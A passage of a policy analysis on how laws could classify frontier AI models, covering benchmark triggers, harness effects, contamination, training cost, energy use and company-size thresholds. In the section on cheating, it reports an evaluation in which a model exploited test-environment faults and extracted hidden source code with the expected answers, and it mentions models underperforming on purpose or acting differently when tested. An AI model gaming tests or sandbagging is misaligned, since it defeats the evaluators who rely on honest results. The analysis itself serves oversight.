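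It would be safer to test a model's ability with its safeguards off when deciding whether it belongs in the class, and with them on when deciding whether its developer has done enough. Developers can supply a version without safeguards for the first kind of test. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards.

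A second trigger is useful only if it adds information to the first. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that scores on many popular safety benchmarks rise and fall with general ability. These benchmarks include GPQA, a version of which is already part of the European capability score, and TruthfulQA, which Vanschoren lists as relevant to manipulation. A dual trigger built from them would largely measure general ability twice. Worse, if a high score is taken as a sign of safety, models would appear safer as they became more capable.

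Tests of a particular dangerous skill avoid the second of these problems, but the choice of test still matters. The software developer Simon Willison lists OpenAI's own results on two cybersecurity tests for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 30.3%. A legal cut-off of 50% on ExploitBench would cover both models, but the same cut-off on ExploitGym would cover neither. An authority would have to set a separate cut-off for each test and justify it by the harm a model at that level could help cause.

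### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Eriksson and colleagues at the Commission's science service reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the benchmark faults these describe into nine groups. Three of the seven researchers also edited Vanschoren's study. The team deliberately chose publications that criticise benchmarks, so the review shows what can go wrong but not how often.

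The most basic fault is weak construct validity, meaning that a test does not measure what it is meant to measure. In one case from the review, a program that appeared to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays had instead learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Similarly, a biology quiz may test a model's recall of facts, while an attacker would need help with laboratory work.

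Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes models look better than they are at messy work, and cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. METR found some support for this when it added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. How much the bias matters depends on the hazard. Breaking into a computer has a clear result, so a well-made hacking test can closely resemble a real attack. Planning a biological attack takes more judgement, so a score from exam questions could exaggerate the danger.

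Human uplift studies are a partial remedy. Researchers give some participants access to a model and compare their performance with that of participants without it. These studies measure something closer to actual harm, but they are too slow to serve as a trigger, so they belong in the second tier.

Poor documentation is easier to fix. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks. Only four came with scripts for repeating the results, and no more than ten reported repeated runs or statistical significance. A regulator could refuse to use a benchmark without these. Eriksson and colleagues want standard methods for judging whether a benchmark deserves trust, and conclude that officials cannot yet rely mainly on benchmarks for assurance that models are safe. Regulators could still use a score to start an examination whose outcome also depends on other evidence.

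### Faulty questions and memorised answers

Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed adding samples from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, to the European capability score. Four months after their study appeared, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

The benchmark has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. In each task, the model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

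About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are therefore faulty. A model that wrote good repairs but did not meet the unstated requirements would score at most about 84%, and the best published result was already 80.9%. Reaching a legal cut-off of 85% through good repairs alone would have been nearly impossible.

Models could earn some of those points through memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about six percentage points. On one of them, its written reasoning included information memorized from the software's release notes, which revealed the missing requirement. Researchers call this contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers were in the training data. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original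 repair or exact details of the description, and Google's model could do so when given only a task's identification number.

Faulty questions lower a model's score and contamination raises it, but the two effects may not cancel out, because each model has memorised different material.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best result on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. A review led by AI agents classed 200 tasks as broken, human engineers classed 249 as broken, and OpenAI estimates the share at about 30%. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from sound tasks,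 so at least 10 of the leading model's 80.3 points came from broken ones.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in how people interpret them. However, it helped create SWE-bench Verified, and it published examples that other programmers can check.

Auditing a benchmark before giving it legal force deals adequately with faulty questions, but it takes a lot of work. The two audits required at least 828 and 1,430 individual reviews by engineers. Auditing does not prevent contamination, which can begin as soon as the questions are public.

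### Public or secret questions

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the test questions secret. The review by Eriksson and colleagues illustrates the problem with GPT-4, which in 2023 regularly solved easy problems from a programming competition site if they had appeared before 5 September 2021, but solved none of the later ones that researchers tried. Developers rarely help outsiders detect contamination. In another analysis, only nine of 30 models came with a report on the overlap between training and test data.

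If benchmark questions are secret, a provider cannot easily bring a legal challenge against a classification that depends on them. Secrecy can also hide mistakes. Engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tasks, but a secret benchmark might contain as many faults without anyone outside noticing. The developer may also be able to record the questions if the evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's own computers.

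A mixture of public and secret material seems better than either alone. AI Luminate uses both public and private prompts. A regulator could publish the method, sample questions and the error rate, but publish the current questions only after replacing them. Independent reviewers could inspect the secret questions before they are used. This would probably be enough for tests of general ability. For biological weapons, even old questions may be too dangerous to publish, so the regulator would have to rely on reviewers with security clearance, and a provider would need a way to raise objections with those reviewers.

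### The software around the model

A test score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long histories, using features OpenAI designed.

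| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points | Approximate cost, Standard and Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 and $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 and $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 and $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 and $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 and $21,000 |
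| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 and $23,000 |

ARC Prize published Astra's best scores in the two harnesses on the same day: 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. Changing the harness affected the score more than changing the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

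Score comparisons easily mislead when they leave out the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the adapter to measure how well a model works with its provider's own features. For a trigger based on danger, the higher result is the better guide, because users can get that performance. Which result a developer prefers to report may depend on the consequences. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure. If a score above 90% brought legal duties, the company could just as truthfully report 62.7%.

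A law could require tests in both harnesses and count the better result. This would stop developers from choosing a convenient harness, but it would not show the most a model can do. ARC Prize also tried a set-up that let Astra write and run code, and the model built its own route-finders and planning tools for the games. Someone may always develop a better harness after release, so a regulator should treat any score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability and repeat the test when methods improve.

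### Cheating and a shortage of hard tasks

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much one scoring decision can change a result. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

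METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. If a law had set a cut-off at 16 hours, the treatment of cheating would have decided whether the model was covered. The 95% range around the 71-hour estimate was also very wide, running from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

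METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. An official would have needed to make the same kind of judgement, which is possible under a designation procedure but not under an automatic cut-off.

Fixing the scoring rule in advance would make the result predictable. But if cheating always counts as failure, a model that breaks into its test environment may escape regulation because it scores lower than an equally able model that follows the rules. It would make more sense to treat frequent cheating as a separate reason for closer examination, since it is evidence of both skill and unwanted behaviour. Models may also underperform deliberately or behave differently when they recognise a test, and no scoring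 rule can fully correct for that.

Part of the uncertainty came from a shortage of difficult tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The best models were therefore close to the limit of what the set could measure.

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added some that they estimate would take people far longer, though they also say in the full title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. New tasks can also change the scores of old models. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A provider could therefore enter or leave the regulated class without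 changing its model. A law would need a transition rule, such as keeping existing classifications until the authority has reviewed each one.

### Timing, cost and control of the tests

Duties that apply before training ends still need a compute trigger, because a final score exists only after training and tests of unfinished versions don't show what the finished model will be able to do. Even after training, some evaluations take weeks or months, according to research that Eriksson and colleagues cite, whereas the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the capability condition. METR warns in its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity may delay results for some models and that others may get none.

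Cost is a smaller obstacle for large models. Each ARC-AGI-3 run with Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000, far above the $1,000 per benchmark that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest. But at Heim and Koessler's prices, training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, so even the most expensive run would add less than 1%. Such tests would be a heavier burden if every small developer had to pay for many of them. Vanschoren's tiers would largely prevent this, and he also suggests shared testing facilities. Finding skilled evaluators may be harder than funding the tests.

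Independent testers reduce the risk that a developer will choose favourable methods, but they currently depend on the developer's cooperation. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block some of them, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR later studied AI progress at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers advance faster.

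Such arrangements may be acceptable for voluntary research, where the alternative is often no outside access. But if a score has legal consequences, the authority would need a statutory right to test the model, with and without its safeguards, and to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval. The provider would need enough access to the method and results to challenge a mistake.

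## Estimates of training cost, energy use and company size

A regulator can estimate a model's training cost and electricity use from the amount of compute used to train it, without testing the model. Company accounts are less directly related to the model, since they show only how much the developer earns and spends. All of these figures are easier to obtain than a reliable test score, but their value as added criteria depends on how much information they add to the compute count.

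### Converting operations into dollars and electricity

The conversion needs three assumptions about the chips: how fast each one works in practice, what an hour of its time costs, and how much power it draws together with its cooling and other equipment. For Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, reasonable round figures are 4 × 10^14 operations per second, $2 per hour and 1.4 kilowatts. A training run of 10^26 operations then works out as follows:

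10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

69.4 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

69.4 million chip-hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 97 million kilowatt-hours, or 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $7 million. If a developer rents its chips, the rent normally covers this cost. Training a model at the European threshold of 10^25 operations takes a tenth of each amount.

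The price and power figures agree well with an estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI reckons that its training took 246 million H100-hours, $490 million and 310 GWh. It assumes a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. For power, it starts from the chip's maximum of 0.7 kilowatts, multiplies by 2.03 for other computing equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, and then takes three-quarters of the result because chips seldom run at their maximum:

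0.7 × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 1.28 kW

At 1.28 kilowatts, the run of 10^26 operations would use 89 GWh instead of 97. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 in a separate estimate of the world's AI power use, to allow for everything else on the site. This is close to the 2.44 used for Grok 4. The electricity price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour is a little below Epoch AI's range for Grok 4, which is 8 to 20 cents. Even at 20 cents, electricity for the run would cost only about $19 million.

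A chip's working speed depends on how busy the developer's software keeps it. DeepSeek reports that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, which would buy 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. To perform the model's 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip would have to average about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second. At that speed and price, 10^26 operations would cost about $168 million.

Older estimates are lower. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, and Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* reports a rough figure of $70 million to $100 million from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The $100 million condition in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have exempted some models above the bill's compute threshold if 10^26 operations cost $70 million, but none if they cost $139 million.

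### How prices and better chips shift a fixed threshold

Computation gets cheaper over the long run, so developers can use more of it each year without crossing a fixed dollar threshold. The increase is about 39% a year if the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as in the estimate Heim and Koessler cite.

In 2026, however, chip rental prices rose because demand exceeded supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. EconoTimes, a minor outlet, reports in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) that by mid-October the transaction price was higher still and the median advertised price was well above it. The cloud company Nebius charged even more for on-demand chips. CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing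 power soars* describes its October increase as the second in three months, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists the new rates.

| H100 price per hour | Type of price | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contract, October 2025 | $118 million | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 | $163 million | 6.1 × 10^25 |
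| $2.74 | Actual transactions, mid-October 2026 | $190 million | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $245 million | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| $4.50 | Nebius on demand, from October 2026 | $313 million | 3.2 × 10^25 |

Every row of the table uses the same working speed for the chip, 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Only the top two rows are for the same type of contract, and between them the amount of computation $100 million buys falls by 28% in five months.

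Newer chips do more work per hour but also cost more. Nebius charges $8.50 per hour for Nvidia's B200, about 1.9 times its H100 price, so the B200 is cheaper only if it is more than 1.9 times as fast. If it performs 9 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, a run of 10^26 operations would take 31 million chip-hours and cost $262 million. This is less than the $313 million Nebius would charge for the same run on H100s, but almost twice the original $139 million.

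Rents for the newer chip may have risen faster too. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents have risen 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100 since January 2026. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's rental price at $9.52, which would raise the cost of the run to $294 million.

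A dollar threshold can therefore become stricter or looser for reasons unrelated to the models. Whether a run crosses it also depends on which price the law uses. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations in mid-October would have cost $95 million at the transaction price and $123 million at the advertised price, so only the advertised price would have put it over a $100 million threshold. SB 1047 specified the average market price of cloud computing, which could mean either. A regulator could remove the uncertainty by publishing an official price for each chip-hour, adjusted for the chip's speed. But the cost of computation would then be the compute total multiplied by a constant, so a cost criterion would add nothing to a compute threshold.

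The energy needed for a given amount of compute changes more steadily than its cost, because a shortage raises a chip's price but not its electricity consumption. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. After four years, new hardware can do about 1.4^4 ≈ 3.8 times as much work per kilowatt-hour. On typical 2026 hardware, 10^26 operations would therefore need about 25 GWh, compared with 97 GWh on H100s. By 2026, a training run could use about 3.8 × 10^26 operations before reaching a threshold set at 97 GWh in 2022.

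### What to include in a model's cost

The calculations so far cover only chip time during the final training run and assume that the developer rents the chips. A developer that buys its chips could report a very different figure for the same run.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, prefer to charge a training run for the value that its hardware loses while the run lasts. They assume that hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year, which gives this approximation for short periods:

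hardware cost ≈ value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip with a hypothetical price of $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, loses about $1.47 of value per hour. This figure spreads a yearly rate of decline of 0.32, which corresponds to the 28% loss, over the 8,760 hours in a year. At $1.47 per hour, 69.4 million chip-hours cost $102 million, or $109 million with electricity. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips, which cost $1.3 billion to buy. The same training run costs $109 million, $139 million or $1.3 billion, depending on whether the law counts lost value plus electricity, rent or the purchase price.

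Estimates of a model's training cost vary widely with the method used. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity, on equipment bought for $800 million. Across the models they studied, estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those based on depreciation and electricity. The purchase price measures how much money a company must raise before it can start training, which is useful to legislators who want to know who can enter the market. It is a poor measure of one model's cost, because the company will use the same chips for many others.

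From 2016, the cost of training the leading models rose about 2.4-fold a year by the lost-value method and 2.5-fold by the rental method. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, growth of 2.4-fold a year would raise the cost to $100 million in about a year and to about $310 million by July 2025, when Grok 4 appeared. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, $490 million by both methods, is above that trend. A fixed dollar threshold therefore soon covers every leading model, even if it still excludes most small developers.

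Experiments and staff add a great deal to the cost of the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing GPT-4, GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of it, hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for only 2% to 6%. When they excluded equity from staff pay, the staff portion fell to between about a fifth and a third, so a start-up's total cost depends partly on how investors value the company. They assumed that all of development used 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run.

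Newer evidence suggests that the upper end of that range is more realistic, or even too low. Epoch AI compared final training runs with all research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they prepared to go public. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final runs accounted for less than a quarter of the total at each company. However, these totals cover whole companies, so they include work on models that were never released.

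The estimated training cost of DeepSeek-V3 depends heavily on the accounting rule. The estimates below start with DeepSeek's own figure and apply the ratios that Cottier and colleagues found for other companies, so they indicate only the likely scale.

| What the law counts | Estimated cost of DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Final training run | $5.6 million |
| Final run, experiments and failed runs | $7 million to $22 million |
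| The same, with research staff | $9 million to $44 million |
| Purchase price of the hardware, at 10 to 100 times the cost of using it | $56 million to $560 million |

None of these rows includes R1, the reasoning model from which DeepSeek transferred abilities to V3. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that leaving out R1 made V3 look much cheaper than it was. DeepSeek's first paper on R1 gave no cost, but the version published in *Nature* in September 2025 reported a training cost of about $294,000. At that cost, R1 would add little to any row, and a $100 million threshold would have missed V3 under every rule except the one based on purchase price. Adding a cost criterion to the European compute threshold would probably not have brought this efficient model into scope.

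Casper and colleagues would count all technical spending on a model's development, including data preparation, teacher models, and versions that the developer trained and discarded. The European Commission's guidelines on compute leave out discarded experiments, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving out discarded versions as well. Casper and colleagues regard such exclusions as loopholes because a developer can move work into an excluded category.

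If discarded work counts towards a threshold, a team that tries ten designs and releases one may exceed it when a luckier team does not, although the released models are equally capable. The team would also have to divide shared experiments among the models they helped. For a rule about dangerous capability, it seems better to count a teacher model, which passes on its abilities, than an experiment that led nowhere. Auditors would need clear evidence to tell the two apart, and the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose would supply some of it.

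The proposal makes two exceptions. A developer would not count the cost of free public resources, such as an open model made by someone else, unless the developer had released them shortly before, for example in the previous six months. Without that limit, a company could publish a half-finished model and then complete it at almost no counted cost. Developers could also exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering images of child abuse out of the training data, if they showed that it did not also make the model more capable.

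Even this broad count leaves out human labour and hardware purchases. It seems to include human-written training data, which Casper and colleagues describe as expensive but requiring no computation. That data is the best reason to make cost a separate criterion. A developer that pays specialists $80 million to write training examples adds nothing to its compute total, while one that generates examples by machine may use a lot of compute for little money. Casper and colleagues therefore want separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the duties. A cost threshold would also help when a developer buys answers from another company's model, because the developer has invoices but cannot tell how much compute the answers took.

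A rule that covers models exceeding either a compute threshold or a cost threshold is harder to evade than one that requires both, as SB 1047 did, but the benefit depends on what the cost figure includes. If it includes only rented computation, it will closely track compute. Including data and staff adds information but makes the figure harder to audit.

### Electricity as a sign of scale

Electricity has an advantage over the other measures because outsiders can observe it. A large data centre needs a grid connection or its own power station, and its cooling equipment is visible from the air. Ostrovsky's guide includes a satellite image from an Epoch AI project that tracks data centre construction, with the cooling equipment at a Meta site outlined. A developer could misreport its chip-hours more easily than it could hide the power supply they require.

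A regulator can work out the most training a site could do from its power supply. xAI built a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. That is enough power for 100,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A 10-megawatt site could run about 7,000 H100s and would not reach 10^26 operations even in a year. With 2026 hardware, which does 3.8 times as much work for the same energy, the same site would need three and a half months. The regulator therefore needs to know which chips a site contains before it can rule out a training run of that size.

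Power use reveals much less about what the chips are doing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. If final training runs used less than a quarter of the research half, they used less than an eighth of the total, spread across several models. At the end of that year, OpenAI had chips equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. Together, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations, which takes 69.4 million chip-hours, in 41 hours, so the run would hardly show in the company's yearly electricity bill.

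OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so most AI computing takes place elsewhere. A cloud company's data centre may serve hundreds of customers, none of them training a large model. A developer can also spread one training run over several sites, as Ostrovsky expects leading companies to do if their power needs outgrow the largest power stations. A threshold for each site would miss such a run, while a threshold for each model would require the developer's own records and lose the advantage of outside observation.

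An energy threshold also treats developers with older hardware more strictly. Suppose one developer performs 10^26 operations on H100s and another does the same on chips two years newer. The first uses 97 GWh and the second about 50, so a threshold of 75 GWh covers only the first, even though the models may be equally dangerous. Efficient cooling has a similar effect to newer chips, since less than half of a data centre's power reaches the AI chips.

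Energy use can include the computation a model does after release, which training compute leaves out. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model. At that rate, the 97 GWh used by the training run would cover about 162 billion messages, or about five and a half months of a billion users each sending one message a day.

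Energy use is a possible but imprecise measure of how heavily people use a model. AI agents that work through long tasks use far more energy than chatbots, so a few programmers using agents could account for as much electricity as many casual chatbot users. A more efficient version of a model could also gain users while its energy use fell. A regulator that wants to know how many people depend on a service can learn more by asking for user numbers.

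Because of these limits, energy use is suited to a supporting role. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act, which lists the criteria for designating models, treats energy consumption this way, as an indication of compute. If a site's power supply could support ten times the compute that a developer reports, the regulator has a reason to ask what else the site does.

### Electricity as an environmental harm

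Some people want the law to consider energy use because of its effect on the environment, regardless of what it indicates about a model's capability. That is a separate purpose and requires different duties.

The harm from a kilowatt-hour depends on its source. xAI trained Grok 4 mainly on electricity from gas turbines, and Epoch AI estimates that this emitted 154,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and used 754 million litres of water. The same method gives about 48,000 tonnes for the 97 GWh H100 run. Training the same model on wind or solar power would cause only a small fraction of these emissions.

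Ostrovsky describes the effect on the world's climate as modest so far, citing a 2025 International Energy Agency report that attributes less than 1% of global carbon dioxide emissions to data centres of all kinds. Local effects can be more serious. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in parts of Memphis near xAI's data centre after the company installed the turbines. The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. An independent monitor blamed data centres for up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, but other observers blame faulty forecasts by the grid operator.

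Putting a model in the systemic-risk class would do little about any of this. The provider would have to test the model for dangerous abilities and protect it from theft, but its turbines would emit as much as before. People in Memphis would gain more from pollution controls on the turbines, and electricity customers would gain more from a rule that made data centres pay for new power lines. Such rules should apply to a site regardless of how dangerous its models are, because harmless models can cause as much pollution. They should also cover serving customers and running experiments, because final training accounts for a minority of AI electricity use.

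An environmental agency could collect data on each site's energy consumption and fuel sources, and the AI regulator could use the same data to check compute reports. The two would need separate thresholds, because the level of energy use that matters for local air quality has no particular connection with a model's ability to assist an attack.

### Regulating companies by their research spending

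Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of individual models. Their rules would apply to the whole operation of any company that spent enough on advanced AI. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is one that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say that a law could instead count only spending on compute, or combine the two measures.

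One argument for rules based on company size is that companies change more slowly than models. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from further training with reinforcement learning and from reasoning for longer before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming, but probably took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule based on company spending would have covered OpenAI even though one based on training compute would have missed o1-mini.

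A spending threshold would also avoid some questions about what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how a law should treat a model that keeps learning after release, or one whose design came from a larger model that the law already covered. States could answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not another. Under their approach, regulators would not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. A covered company would report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found, wherever they appeared.

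Some dangers come from the company rather than from one model. A thief might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for misuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but together they could be, and testing each model separately would not reveal this.

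They compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators approve each product, since a medicine does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks works well for companies that constantly update an online service, but less well for a model whose parameters the developer has published, because changes at the company do not alter existing copies.

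The proposal also aims to spare small firms and focus the government's scarce expertise on the few companies at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies. People disagree about how much compute thresholds burden start-ups, but a $1 billion spending threshold would clearly exempt nearly all of them.

By a rough calculation, $1 billion of research spending and 10^26 operations are nearly the same threshold for a conventional developer. Suppose a company makes one model, with a final training run of 10^26 operations that costs $139 million. If that run is a quarter of its research computing, the company spends $556 million on computing. If staff account for 29% to 49% of total spending, as they did for the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, the total is between about $780 million and $1.1 billion.

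They differ for an unusually efficient developer. On the same assumptions, a company whose only project was a model like DeepSeek-V3 would spend about $32 million to $44 million, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

Research spending has the same accounting problems as the cost of a model. A company that buys $1.3 billion of chips could exceed the $1 billion threshold in the year of purchase, or stay below it for years if it counted only depreciation. A large technology company would also have to separate research on general-purpose AI from research on advertising or search. These choices matter less for the biggest developers, whose spending is far above $1 billion. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models.

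Companies could try to divide their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and that a regulator watching so few companies would easily notice any attempt. Their reply is persuasive for established developers, but less so for a new venture with several backers and no public accounts.

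### Revenue and the newly funded firm

California, New York and Illinois measure company size by revenue rather than research spending, and place their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million a year. Revenue is easier to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. It also shows whether a company can pay for an audit. But it is a weak indicator of what a company is building, especially in an industry where developers spend far more than they earn.

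Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, which come from the company's reported projections, imply expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion. Anthropic exceeds both the spending and revenue thresholds, but a younger company might exceed only the spending threshold. For example, a start-up with no product to sell might raise $2 billion and spend $1.2 billion of it on research in its first year. A revenue threshold would not cover this company, but the spending threshold would cover it immediately, or from the start of the year if it had planned to spend that much.

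A company's revenue can also rise sharply before its legal duties change. Ostrovsky reports that the revenue of the fastest-growing leading developer increased about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company's revenue could grow from $60 million to $600 million in a year, but the heavier duties would not begin until the following January. The company might release several powerful models before then.

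Neither measure covers a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply. The firm might adapt a capable open model to biological research, or copy methods that a larger company spent billions to discover. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that regulating large companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They still consider it necessary, because new kinds of danger would continue to appear first at the leading developers. For models behind the frontier, they admit that they have no very good answer, and suggest investing heavily in making essential services more resistant to attack.

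How soon this gap becomes serious depends partly on whether small companies can catch up cheaply. Epoch AI doubts that they can, because MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs. Even with published research available, they still have to find out what works. A developer's total research budget is therefore a better indicator of what it takes to follow the leaders than the cost of a single run such as DeepSeek-V3's. This evidence applies to companies that train their own general-purpose models, not to firms that download one and modify it for a few thousand dollars.

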